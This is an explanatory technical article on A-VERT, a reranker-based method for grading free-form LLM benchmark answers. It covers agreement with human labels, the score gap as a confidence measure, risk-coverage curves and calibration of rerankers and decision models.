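Aguirre and colleagues tested the method on responses from three open-weight models: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct from Meta, Qwen3 30B A3B from Alibaba and GPT-OSS 20B from OpenAI. Each model answered the first 60 questions in each of 91 subtasks (20 from bAbI, 57 from MMLU and 14 from MMLU-Pro), for a total of 5,460 responses per model and 16,380 in all. The models received each question as an ordinary chat message, without worked examples or formatting instructions, and could write up to 7,000 tokens, including any reasoning.

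Human annotators labelled all 16,380 responses. They marked a response as correct if it corresponded to the target, and as wrong if the model refused, objected that the question was flawed or ran out of tokens. A-VERT also counts a response that runs out of tokens as wrong. Any such responses in the totals count as agreement with the annotators, even though the scoring model didn't assess them.

Six rerankers and five embedding models then graded these responses. The developers tried each model with the plain targets and the expanded targets, both with and without the instruction. Some models do not accept instructions, so only two of these four configurations applied to them.

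Expanding the targets improved the results every time, and the models that accept instructions did better with one. The instruction changes the criterion the scoring model applies. Expansion changes the texts it compares and gives each group more chances to produce a high score, so the improvement from expansion could come from the better wording, the larger number of texts, or both.

### How well the verdicts matched the human labels

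The table shows eight of the eleven scoring models, each in its best configuration. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of correct responses accepted and the percentage of wrong responses rejected, so the second percentage can be calculated from the first and the published balanced accuracy. F1 combines the percentage of correct responses accepted with the percentage of accepted responses that are correct.

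| Scoring model | Parameters (billions) | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses rejected | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 8 | 98.7% | 92.5% | 0.986 | 0.956 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-4B | 4 | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.984 | 0.955 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | 0.6 | 96.2% | 92.2% | 0.972 | 0.942 |
| gte-reranker-modernbert-base | 0.15 | 93.8% | 91.6% | 0.959 | 0.927 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 0.6 | 76.9% | 88.9% | 0.858 | 0.829 |
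| jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual | 0.3 | 77.2% | 86.0% | 0.857 | 0.816 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 8 | 81.9% | 87.5% | 0.888 | 0.847 |
| gte-modernbert-base (embedding) | 0.15 | 62.9% | 85.5% | 0.758 | 0.742 |

Balanced accuracy is a better guide than F1 here because about 82% of the responses were correct, judging from the published figures. A program that accepted every response would have an F1 of 0.90, higher than four of the models in the table, but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

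Model size made little difference. The smallest Qwen3 reranker came within 0.014 of the largest, and the GTE reranker, with 150 million parameters, beat an embedding model more than 50 times its size. Among the three Qwen3 embedding models, the one with 4 billion parameters did slightly worse than the one with 0.6 billion.

Processing the two texts together mattered more, but it did not guarantee a good result. The GTE reranker scored 0.185 higher than the GTE embedding model of the same size, while the BGE and Jina rerankers did worse than the best embedding model. The GTE reranker also runs without an instruction, so the lack of one does not explain the BGE and Jina results. Jina's model accepts only 1,024 tokens, so it may have missed the end of long responses, where the answer often comes. BGE's model accepts 8,192 tokens, so that explanation does not apply to it.

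The weaker models differ from the stronger ones mainly in how many correct responses they reject. The share of wrong responses rejected ranges from about 86% to 93%, while the share of correct responses accepted ranges from 63% to 99%. The group sizes probably explain much of this. A four-option question has 15 wrong candidates and 5 correct ones, so when the scores are noisy, the highest score is more likely to belong to a wrong candidate. Noisy scores therefore tend to make a model reject the response, which is a mistake only when the response is correct.

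At these rates, the best reranker rejected roughly 175 correct responses and accepted roughly 215 wrong ones. Nearly four fifths of all responses came from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, so the combined results mostly describe multiple-choice questions that a model answered in its own words.

### Scores for whole subtasks

Benchmark users often care more about a model's overall score than about single verdicts. Aguirre and colleagues therefore compared the scores that A-VERT and the annotators gave on each subtask, using the largest Qwen3 reranker. A straight line fitted to these pairs of scores accounted for 96.7% of the variation (R² = 0.967).

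This test is less demanding than agreement on each response. If A-VERT rejects three correct responses in a subtask and accepts three wrong ones, the mistakes cancel and the subtask's score is exactly right. R² would also stay at 1 if a grader took five points off every score. Because some subtasks are much harder than others, a grader can make a fair number of mistakes and still produce scores that rise and fall with the human ones.

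In the same comparison, the standard scoring methods followed the human scores less closely than A-VERT did. The bAbI method extracted the word after "Answer:" and required an exact match. The MMLU method applied a regex and then required an exact match, and the MMLU-Pro method used the log-probabilities of the option letters. All three used prompts with three worked examples, while A-VERT and the annotators graded responses to prompts with no examples. The standard methods therefore scored different model behavior from what the annotators labelled, and some of the disagreement comes from this difference in prompts.

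Several subtasks show the effect. Exact match gave higher scores than A-VERT on a bAbI task that requires inferring an animal's color from the color of others of its kind, apparently because the worked examples had shown the models that they should make this inference. On a route-finding task, the models did better when they could answer freely. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, log-probability scoring gave much lower results than A-VERT because it did not let the models work out an answer. These differences support the developers' case for testing models the way people use them, but they do not show how much better A-VERT is at grading a given response.

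### Refusals, missing wrong answers and other limits

A-VERT always chooses one of its two groups, even if the response belongs in neither. A judge prompt in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, allows for responses that match none of the options. The judge receives the question, the options and the response, and picks the option closest in meaning, or outputs Z if none is similar. A program can then count Z as wrong or set the response aside. A-VERT could do something similar by requiring a minimum score for the best candidate, but then somebody would again have to choose a threshold.

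A-VERT will reject most refusals on multiple-choice tests. If a refusal is equally unlike all ten options of a question, the correct option has about a one in ten chance of scoring highest. The chance rises to one in four with four options, and to one in two with a single wrong answer.

The wrong group could also include refusals. Aguirre and colleagues define it broadly enough to cover them, and one of their examples, for a question about the color of the sky, is a suggestion to ask a meteorologist. But in the experiment, they filled the wrong groups only with alternative answers. They propose separate groups for refusals and for complaints about faulty questions, and report that they came across such responses but found no consistent way to extract them.

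The method also needs at least one text in each group. If a benchmark gives only a question and a target, someone has to write plausible wrong answers or generate them with a model. The verdicts will then depend on how well those wrong answers cover the mistakes models actually make.

A-VERT also does not apply directly to code, summaries or translations. Two correct programs can share almost no lines, and one wrong character can break a program that otherwise matches the target. Summaries and translations can be good in many ways and are often partly right, which can't be captured by sorting them into right and wrong groups. The developers suggest that embedding models trained on code might extend the method to programs.

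Aguirre and colleagues have continued to work on their software, a-vert. PyPI's *recent updates for a-vert*, a feed from the public index of Python packages, lists seven versions, from 0.2.0 on 27 November 2025 to 0.3.5 on 3 April 2026. The documentation for version 0.2.0 includes a command for running tests beyond the three published benchmarks, but gives no accuracy figures for them. One of these tests appears to be BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. By version 0.3.5, users could set a different instruction for each task, such as telling the reranker to look for equivalent expressions in a mathematics benchmark and to check dates in a history benchmark. The documentation for that version still quotes the accuracy from the October 2025 paper and gives no measurements of the effect of task-specific instructions.

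## The gap between group scores as a measure of confidence

A-VERT returns a verdict even when the best correct candidate and the best wrong candidate have almost the same score. To tell close decisions from clear ones, Aguirre and colleagues propose the score gap, which is the difference between the two groups' normalised scores. A gap of 0 means that both groups fit the response equally well, and a gap of 1 means that one group scores 1 and the other 0.

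Because the two normalised scores add up to 1, the gap holds the same information as the higher score alone. A winning score of 0.70 always comes with a gap of 0.40, and a winning score of 0.95 with a gap of 0.90.

The verdict is supposed to separate correct responses from wrong ones, and the gap should be wider when that verdict is right, meaning it agrees with the human label. Rejecting "1919" is a right verdict about a wrong response, so it should come with a wide gap, just as accepting "1918" should.

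### Gaps for right and wrong verdicts

Aguirre and colleagues plotted the gaps for their best scoring model, Qwen3-Reranker-8B. They drew one box plot for each cell of the confusion matrix, with separate panels for bAbI and for the two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. In each plot, a line marks the median and a box covers the middle half of the values. With a good scoring model, the boxes for true positives and true negatives should lie near 1, and those for false positives and false negatives near 0.

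In the plots, gaps are mostly wide where A-VERT's verdict matches the annotators' and mostly narrow where it does not. The difference is clearer on bAbI than on multiple-choice questions. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that this is because exam writers choose wrong options that resemble the right one, so even a correct response fits the wrong group fairly well. A-VERT's target texts may also narrow the gap, because some list every option.

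The developers conclude that users who need higher accuracy can discard verdicts with narrow gaps. They base this on the human labels from their experiment and on seeing the same pattern on both kinds of question. But they did not choose a cut-off, count the verdicts it would discard or measure the accuracy of the rest. They plotted the gaps for only one of their eleven scoring models.

### The same gap from very different scores

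Written in terms of the raw group scores, the gap is

gap = |S_correct − S_wrong| / (S_correct + S_wrong)

The gap shows how much better one group fits than the other, but not whether either fits well, because multiplying both scores by the same number leaves the gap unchanged. The scores in this table are invented.

| Response | S_correct | S_wrong | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct answer | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | accept |
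| Refuses to answer | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.90 | accept |
| Resembles candidates in both groups | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.03 | accept |

The refusal matches nothing, but its gap is as wide as the clear answer's, so discarding narrow gaps would not remove this false positive. If the refusal's two scores were swapped, A-VERT would correctly reject it, but the wide gap would still come from a chance difference between two tiny scores.

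The third response could be a hedge such as "1918 or 1919", for which a narrow gap is appropriate. It could also be a careful answer that discusses every option before choosing the right one. In that case A-VERT's verdict is right, but a user who discards verdicts with narrow gaps would throw it out.

The sigmoid that turns a reranker's logits into scores makes this problem systematic. In the next table, the best correct candidate's logit is always 3 points higher than the best wrong candidate's.

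| Best logits (correct, wrong) | Scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 0.998 and 0.953 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 and −1.5 | 0.82 and 0.18 | 0.64 |
| −3 and −6 | 0.047 and 0.0025 | 0.90 |

For the same difference in logits, the gap grows as the overall fit gets worse. A long response that scores low against every candidate will therefore tend to look more certain than a short one that matches closely. It is also risky to reuse a cut-off with another reranker, because if that reranker's logits are all higher by a constant, its verdicts stay the same but its gaps shrink.

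Using the difference between the logits would remove this dependence on the overall level. It would not reveal refusals, because it also does not measure absolute fit. To detect them, a user needs to keep the higher raw score alongside the gap. As a related improvement for future work, Aguirre and colleagues suggest measuring a baseline similarity with texts from the question's context and using it to normalise the scores.

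### More candidates, more chance matches

The size of the groups affects the gap as well, because A-VERT represents each group by its highest score. Suppose a question has ten options with one candidate text each, and every candidate that does not match the response still has an independent 2% chance of a spurious high score. The chance that at least one of the nine wrong candidates gets one is

1 − 0.98⁹ = 0.17

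For the single correct candidate, the chance of a spurious score is 2%.

A-VERT writes five texts per option, so the wrong group has 45 candidates and the correct group has five. If their errors were independent, the chance would be 60% for the wrong group and 10% for the correct group. But the five texts for an option share most of their words and will often be wrong together, so the true chance for the wrong group should be between 17% and 60%.

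A spurious high score in the wrong group affects the gap differently depending on the response. If the response is correct, the spurious score narrows the gap or reverses the verdict. If it states a wrong option, the wrong group already has a high score, so another high score changes the gap little. If it is a refusal, a chance match with a wrong option produces a rejection with a wide gap. The same gap can therefore be more or less reliable depending on whether A-VERT accepted or rejected the response, and on whether the question had four options or ten.

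Tae and Lee (2026), in *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection*, studied classifiers that label how well a search result matches a query. Even after they adjusted the classifiers' confidence to fit average accuracy, predictions with similar confidence had different gaps between confidence and actual accuracy, depending on the predicted label. Across six datasets, the spread in this gap between labels was 6.6 to 60.8 percentage points. When they shuffled the labels, the spread rarely exceeded 3.0 to 8.1 points, depending on the dataset.

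Tae and Lee then estimated reliability separately for each predicted label. On average, this raised the accuracy of the most trusted half of the predictions from 72.8% to 78.0%. Adding the gap between the two highest label scores did not raise it further. This is unsurprising on the three datasets with only two labels, where the gap gives the same information as the confidence score, as it does in A-VERT. Their classifiers are not answer checkers, but the result is a good reason to examine A-VERT's accepted and rejected responses separately before applying one cut-off to both.

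### The chance of an error, given the gap

The box plots show the gaps for verdicts already known to be right or wrong. A user sees the gap and needs to estimate how likely the verdict is to be wrong. That also depends on how common errors are, which the plots don't show because they leave out the number of verdicts in each group. A-VERT had roughly 13,000 true positives and about 175 false negatives.

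Suppose a grader gives 960 right verdicts and 40 wrong ones, and some cut-off counts the gap as narrow for 10% of the right verdicts and 75% of the wrong ones. The two groups would look well separated in a box plot.

| Gap | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 96 | 30 | 126 | 23.8% |
| Wide | 864 | 10 | 874 | 1.1% |
| All | 960 | 40 | 1,000 | 4.0% |

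Discarding the narrow gaps cuts the error rate from 4.0% to 1.1%, so the developers' advice would work here. But although three quarters of the errors have narrow gaps, fewer than a quarter of the verdicts with narrow gaps are errors. Bayes' rule connects the two figures:

P(wrong | narrow) = P(narrow | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(narrow) = 0.75 × 0.04 / 0.126 = 0.24

The user gives up 96 right verdicts to remove 30 wrong ones. The ten remaining errors all have wide gaps, so the user can't identify them from the scores.

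Now suppose the user runs the same grader on a harder benchmark, where 20% of its verdicts are wrong, and narrow gaps are as common as before among the right verdicts and among the wrong ones. The box plots could look identical. But after the user discards the narrow gaps, 50 of the remaining 770 verdicts are wrong, or 6.5%, which is higher than the 4% error rate on the first benchmark with nothing discarded.

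To find the error rate for a given cut-off, someone has to check a sample of verdicts against human labels. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, define the quantity to measure, for LLM judges that grade without a target answer:

R(t) = E[W | U ≤ t]

Here U is the judge's uncertainty, t is the cut-off, and W is 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. R(t) is the error rate among the verdicts the user keeps. For A-VERT, U could be 1 minus the gap.

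A measured error rate can fall below the true rate by chance, so Badshah and colleagues calculate an upper limit from the number of errors and the number of verdicts kept. In the invented example, ten errors in 874 verdicts give a rate of 1.1%, but the 95% upper limit is about 1.9%. The calculation assumes the user fixed the cut-off before looking at these verdicts. Trying many cut-offs and reporting the best would make the result look better than it is.

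### Risk-coverage curves

The cut-off in the invented case counted 75% of the wrong verdicts as narrow, so it sits at the upper edge of their box. The remaining ten errors lie above the box. Their gaps might barely exceed the cut-off, or they might be the widest of all. Box plots often add lines or dots for values outside the box, but these do not show how many right verdicts have equally wide gaps.

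A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the user keeps more verdicts. *Coverage* is the share of verdicts kept, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them, following the definitions in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024). To draw the curve, the user sorts the verdicts from the widest gap to the narrowest. The selective risk at each point is the number of errors so far divided by the number of verdicts so far. At full coverage, it equals the overall error rate.

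The table gives points on three possible curves for the invented grader. All three have the same ten errors with wide gaps.

| Where the ten errors lie among the 874 wide gaps | Risk at 10% coverage | Risk at 50% coverage | Risk at 87.4% coverage | Risk at 100% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the narrow end | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Spread evenly | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| At the wide end | 10% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 4.0% |

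If the errors occur where the gap is small, a stricter cut-off removes them. If they are spread evenly across gap sizes, a stricter cut-off discards more verdicts without making the rest more accurate. If they occur where the gap is large, the 100 verdicts that look most certain are wrong more than twice as often as the average verdict. A-VERT could produce errors with large gaps, since two raw scores near zero can give a gap close to 1.

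An uninformative score gives a flat curve, because discarding cases at random leaves the expected error rate unchanged at every coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, uses random discarding as its baseline. It also reports the coverage that each score allows at a chosen target risk, and checks on separate data that the error rate stays below the target. For a benchmark, that coverage would show what share of verdicts a user could keep if, for example, no more than 1% of them may be wrong.

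Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, called AURC, where lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this area as the average selective risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage. This average weights errors at the start of the order heavily. If the verdict with the widest gap is wrong, the curve begins at 100% and, with no further errors, is still at 10% after ten verdicts.

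*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) treats this weight as a flaw and proposes a different area, AUGRC. It divides the number of errors kept by the number of all verdicts, including the discarded ones. The result depends only on the accuracy of the verdicts, a, and on the AUROC of the confidence score, which here is the chance that a random right verdict has a wider gap than a random wrong one:

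AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

For a grader with 96% accuracy, this area is 0.0008 if every right verdict has a wider gap than every wrong one, and 0.02 if the gaps are unrelated to whether the verdicts are right. The area is a steadier way to compare confidence scores, but a user who plans to keep only the clearest verdicts still needs to look at the left end of the curve, where a few confident errors matter most.

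Aguirre and colleagues did not publish such a curve for A-VERT. Their software's documentation links to the test data and to the notebooks behind the paper's results, so other researchers should be able to draw separate curves for bAbI and multiple choice, and for accepted and rejected responses.

In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) measured how much it helps to discard doubtful verdicts from a panel of LLM judges. They had the judges choose between two options, took the majority vote as the verdict, and calculated a risk score from the judges' probabilities and disagreements.

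| Test | Error rate, all verdicts | Error rate, lowest-risk half | AUROC, right against wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 23.0% | 6.2% | 0.79 |
| HaluEval (detecting invented facts) | 19.4% | 7.9% | 0.73 |
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 34.3% | 19.5% | 0.70 |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37.1% | 23.8% | 0.65 |

Discarding the less confident half of the verdicts removed most of the errors on MMLU, but on LLMBar almost a quarter of the remaining verdicts were still wrong. A confidence score can therefore be clearly better than chance and still leave many errors among the verdicts with the highest scores. These figures don't predict how A-VERT's gaps would perform, because its methods and tasks are different.

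### Separating answers and separating verdicts

*UNISCALE* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) includes score distributions that look similar to A-VERT's but measure something else. The UniScale system chooses which model to use for each question and how much computation to use. The chosen model can write several lines of reasoning in parallel. A verifier scores each reasoning step from 0 to 1, and the system returns the answer whose steps have the highest average score.

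Huang and colleagues compared these scores with the correctness of 105,840 answers. The system produced these answers by attempting 210 mathematics problems three times in each of 168 configurations.

| Answers | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Incorrect | 0.60 | 0.29 |

The means are far apart, but the distributions overlap widely. An incorrect answer one standard deviation above its group's mean scores 0.89, slightly more than the average correct answer. If the incorrect scores followed a normal distribution, about one in six would exceed the correct mean. Scores cannot go above 1, so that fraction is only a rough estimate.

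The AUROC of 0.81 supports using the scores to rank answers. UniScale uses them this way when it abandons a line of reasoning whose score can no longer exceed that of the best finished one. Across all configurations, this rule cut compute by 79% and lowered accuracy only from 65.4% to 64.5%. The rule would work equally well even if a score of 0.88 did not mean an 88% chance of being correct.

The share of answers scoring above 0.9 that are correct depends on the upper ends of the two distributions and on the base rate, so it can't be read from the AUROC. Huang and colleagues argue that the verifier's errors come from scattered scores and not from a systematic tendency to score wrong answers highly, but the mean and standard deviation are not enough to tell whether this is right. As with the box plots, that depends on how many incorrect answers score near the top.

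The figure also pools answers to different problems, so part of the separation may arise because easy problems get both higher scores and more correct answers than hard ones. Skywork, which developed the verifier, reports a different test, choosing between several answers to the same problem, on seven sets of mathematics problems. With 64 answers per problem from each of three models, picking the answer that the verifier scored highest gave an average accuracy 4.2 to 11.3 points above a single answer, but only 0.5 to 3.1 points above taking the most common answer.

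Selection can also raise the scores of incorrect answers. UniScale returns the highest-scoring of up to 64 parallel attempts, so any incorrect answer it returns has outscored the alternatives. The same effect gives a large wrong group in A-VERT more chances of a spurious high score.

Skywork's example code gives UniScale's verifier only the problem and the response, not a target answer, so the verifier has to judge whether the reasoning looks sound. A-VERT only has to identify which of several known answers a response expresses, which is usually easier. The AUROC of 0.81 for UniScale's verifier therefore does not show how well a reranker separates responses that match the target from those that do not.

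The gap also doesn't measure how well a score separates right verdicts from wrong ones, since UniScale's analysis contains no accept-or-reject verdicts. The two kinds of separation can differ even for a single grader. Verifier A, from the earlier invented example with 40 responses, accepts any response that scores 0.5 or more. If its score is treated as P_correct, the gap is the distance between the score and 1 minus the score.

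| Score | Verdict | Gap | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | accept | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.60 | accept | 0.20 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.20 | reject | 0.60 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.10 | reject | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |

Verifier A's score separates correct from wrong responses with an AUROC of 0.85, but its gap separates right from wrong verdicts with an AUROC of only 0.70. Mistaken verdicts are harder to detect because the score has already been used to reach the verdict. Ba and colleagues' AUROC of 0.79 on MMLU is for separating right from wrong verdicts, while UniScale's 0.81 is for separating correct from wrong answers, so the close numbers don't show that the two methods are about equally good.

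## Turning scores into probabilities

If a verifier scores a response 0.95, a user may want to know how often responses with that score are correct. Neither a reranker's score nor A-VERT's score gap gives this frequency directly. But anyone with a set of labelled responses can measure how far the scores are from the observed frequencies and then fit a *calibration map*, a formula that converts scores into probabilities.

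### Measuring calibration

A *reliability diagram* groups responses into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots the share of correct responses in each bin against the bin's average score. A calibrated verifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the verifier is overconfident, because its scores are higher than the share of correct responses.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number:

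ECE = Σ_b (n_b / M) × |acc_b − conf_b|

n_b is the number of responses in bin b, M is the total number of responses, acc_b is the share of correct responses in the bin, and conf_b is the bin's average score. A perfect ECE is 0. For verifier B in the earlier 40-response example, the four gaps are 0.09, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.50, so the ECE is 0.385. Researchers usually use 10 or 15 bins of equal width. Scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low in the same bin, so the ECE can be lower than the errors in the individual scores.

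The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/M) × Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

A correct response with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one with the same score adds 0.81.

Unlike ECE, the Brier score also measures how well a verifier separates correct responses from wrong ones. Suppose a program gives all 40 responses a score of 0.45, the fraction that are correct. Its ECE is 0, even though its scores don't separate correct responses from wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.248, worse than verifier A's 0.145.

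In the same program, the calibrated scores add up to 18, the true number of correct responses. Verifier A's scores also add up to 18, while verifier B's add up to 33.4. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* argues more generally that calibrated probabilities give reliable estimates of averages but do not necessarily help with decisions about single cases.

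### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Two common calibration maps work on the logit s. If only the probability p is available, s = log(p / (1 − p)).

*Temperature scaling* divides the logit by a number T, the temperature:

p′ = σ(s / T)

A score of 0.95 has a logit of 2.94. Dividing the logit by a temperature of 1.75 gives 1.68, which the sigmoid turns into 0.84. Temperatures above 1 move scores towards 0.5, and temperatures below 1 move them away. A score of 0.5 never changes, because its logit is 0.

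*Platt scaling*, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for an older type of classifier, has two parameters:

p′ = σ(a × s + b)

The slope a spreads the scores out or squeezes them together, and the intercept b moves them all up or down. Temperature scaling is the special case in which a is 1/T and b is 0. With the same slope as before and an intercept of −1, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.66 instead of 0.84.

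To fit either map, the user chooses the parameters that minimize the yes/no loss on labelled examples. The table shows both maps applied to verifier B. A temperature of 5 is close to the best choice for these responses, as are a slope of 1.1 and an intercept of −2.8.

| Scores | 9 of 10 correct | 6 of 10 correct | 2 of 10 correct | 1 of 10 correct | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
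| Verifier B, unchanged | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.385 | 0.330 | 0.85 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.254 | 0.232 | 0.85 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.011 | 0.145 | 0.85 |

Temperature scaling can't fix B's scores because they are all above 0.5 and stay there at any temperature, even for the group in which only one response in ten is correct. Platt scaling can move them below 0.5 and brings them close to the observed frequencies. However, this test is too easy because it uses the same responses that Platt scaling was fitted to, and a fair test needs new ones.

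### Why the order stays the same

As long as T and a are positive, both maps turn a higher score into a higher probability, so the AUROC in the table stays at 0.85. Suppose a verifier gives the wrong response "1919" a score of 0.95 and the correct response "Nineteen eighteen" a score of 0.90. At a temperature of 1.75, these become 0.84 and 0.78. The wrong response still ranks higher, so any cut-off that accepts the correct response still accepts the wrong one too.

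Tae and Lee measured this on a shopping dataset with two labels, relevant and not relevant. Temperature scaling lowered their classifier's ECE from 0.183 to 0.013, but the area under its risk-coverage curve stayed at 0.385. Discarding the least confident half of the predictions would have removed the same ones before and after scaling.

Using more than one map can change how items rank. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fits one Platt map on each half of the data and applies it to the other half, so that no item influences its own probability. The ranking changed slightly because the two halves used different maps.

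*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) describes a way to give each search query its own scale, since a high score for one query may be ordinary for another. This keeps each query's documents in the same order but makes documents for different queries easier to compare. The correlation between a query's average score and the average grade from human annotators rose from 0.538 to 0.795. A grader could also use separate maps from scores to probabilities for accepted and rejected responses, or for questions with four options and questions with ten, but each map would need its own labelled examples.

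### Decision models and the promise of calibrated output

Decision models are supposed to make a separate map from scores to probabilities unnecessary. TypeSafe AI announced the first one, Jev, on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. A request to Jev contains a text or some data, called the *state*, and one or more questions, each with a fixed set of answers. Jev returns a probability for each answer and writes no text. To grade a response, a user could put the question, the target and the response in the state and ask whether the response matches the target.

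TypeSafe describes the probabilities as calibrated and calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, but has not published the method, the training data or the model's architecture. Several companies and developers have since released open-weight decision models, including Kev, Cloudflare's Clef and Perplexity's pplx-decider.

*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 papers from the first nine days after Jev's release and lists earlier methods with outputs similar to a decision model's. One is Qwen3-Reranker, which also returns the probability of "yes" against "no". But a decision model lets the user define the answers in each request, and its developers make calibration a goal of training.

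Jev also returns a "confidence" value, which is not the probability of being right. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, give the formula from its documentation, where K is the number of options and p_max is the highest probability:

confidence = (K × p_max − 1) / (K − 1)

With two options, this is 2 × p_max − 1, the same calculation that gives A-VERT's score gap. A confidence of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of 0.95 with two options and 0.91 with ten.

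Deußer and colleagues tested Jev's probabilities on 37 public datasets and found that calibration depended on the type of question. When Jev chose one of several options, its ECE was 0.028 over 279,925 answers. On eight datasets with a single yes/no question, the ECE was 0.052, and the probabilities of "yes" were slightly too low on average. When a request contained separate yes/no questions about many labels, most of them rare, the ECE was 0.168. The average probability of "yes" in these cases was 20.9%, although only 4.1% of the true answers were "yes".

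Deußer and colleagues gave the same questions to an ordinary language model, Qwen3.8-27B, and read the probabilities it assigned to the permitted answers. Overall, it was about as well calibrated as Jev, with an average ECE over 33 datasets of 0.075, compared with 0.074 for Jev. Jev did better on the yes/no questions, where Qwen's ECE was 0.113.

Combining datasets can also make calibration look better than it is on individual datasets. Tang and Zheng cite a study in which Jev looked for signs of misaligned behaviour in AI systems. The ECE was 0.047 for all the benchmarks together, but the median ECE across individual benchmarks was 0.168. Jev's average probability was too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, so the errors partly cancelled out when the benchmarks were combined.

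According to *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 audit by L. Meng similarly found that Jev's calibration in text classification depended on the task and the form of the question. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this: training can calibrate a model on its training texts, but its probabilities may not be calibrated on other texts.

### Rerankers and decision models on the same passages

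Researchers were concerned about the calibration of neural rerankers before decision models existed. Dinzinger and colleagues cite 2021 work by Penha and Hauff, which found that neural rankers, like other neural networks, can be overconfident. A ranking loss also does not constrain the overall level of the scores.

Dinzinger and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on data from TREC Deep Learning, a series of search evaluations in which human assessors grade passages on a four-point scale. A passage counts as relevant if it gets one of the top two grades, which are for passages that answer the query. The researchers asked the decision models and some ordinary chat models "Does document {doc} answer the query?" They then repeated the test with a looser question, which asked whether the passage was relevant, meaning that it either answers the query or contains information that directly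 addresses it. The rerankers kept their own prompts.

| Model | Type | ECE, "answers the query" | ECE, "relevant to the query" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | reranker | 0.257 (own prompt) | – |
| Prism-9B | reranker | 0.242 (own prompt) | – |
| Qwen3-8B | chat model | 0.231 | 0.383 |
| Kev-8B | decision model | 0.113 | 0.243 |
| Clef-Flash (9B) | decision model | 0.112 | 0.140 |
| Kev-27B | decision model | 0.076 | 0.156 |
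| Jev | decision model | 0.075 | 0.224 |

With the first question, the decision models in the table were much better calibrated than the published rerankers. With the second, Jev's ECE tripled and Kev-8B's was almost as high as Qwen3-Reranker-8B's. Jev's ranking hardly changed (its average nDCG went from 62.2 to 62.7), so the new wording mainly shifted the probabilities, probably upwards, while the assessors' labels still depended on whether the text answered the query.

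The wording of a grading question could matter in the same way. If the target is "November 1918", the response "1918" may pass when the question is "Is the response consistent with the target?" but fail when it is "Does the response give the same answer as the target?", because the response omits the month. A probability can therefore be accurate for the first question and too high for the second.

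Jev's best result also depended on receiving all 100 candidate passages for a query at once, as the decision models did for the figures in the table. When Jev received one passage at a time, its ECE was 0.125 with the first question and 0.260 with the second. A grader that checks one response against one target is closer to the one-passage setup.

Better calibration did not make up for worse ranking when Dinzinger and colleagues kept every passage with a probability of at least 0.5. Kev-4B was better calibrated than the reranker Prism-4B but ranked passages less well, and it reached an F1 of 42.6 out of 100, compared with 51.0 for Prism-4B. A different cut-off would have raised Kev-4B's F1 by only 1.4 points.

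The researchers also tested whether the probabilities could be used to count relevant passages, by adding them up for each query and comparing the sum with the true number. Jev's sums were off by 6.3 passages on average, and Qwen3-Reranker-8B's by 12.9. Always guessing the median would have been off by 8.6. Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary chat model, was the most accurate, at 5.8. Adding up a grader's probabilities would estimate how many responses are correct, so poor calibration would distort the benchmark score even without a cut-off.

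### Calibrating a reranker during training

A reranker can reach similar calibration without being trained as a decision model if its training includes a plain yes/no loss. Dinzinger and colleagues trained two rerankers this way. The one with 9 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.111, practically the same as Clef-Flash, which is built on the same Qwen model, and it ranked passages better than Clef-Flash did. The one with 27 billion parameters was less well calibrated than Kev-27B, with an ECE of 0.110 compared with 0.076.

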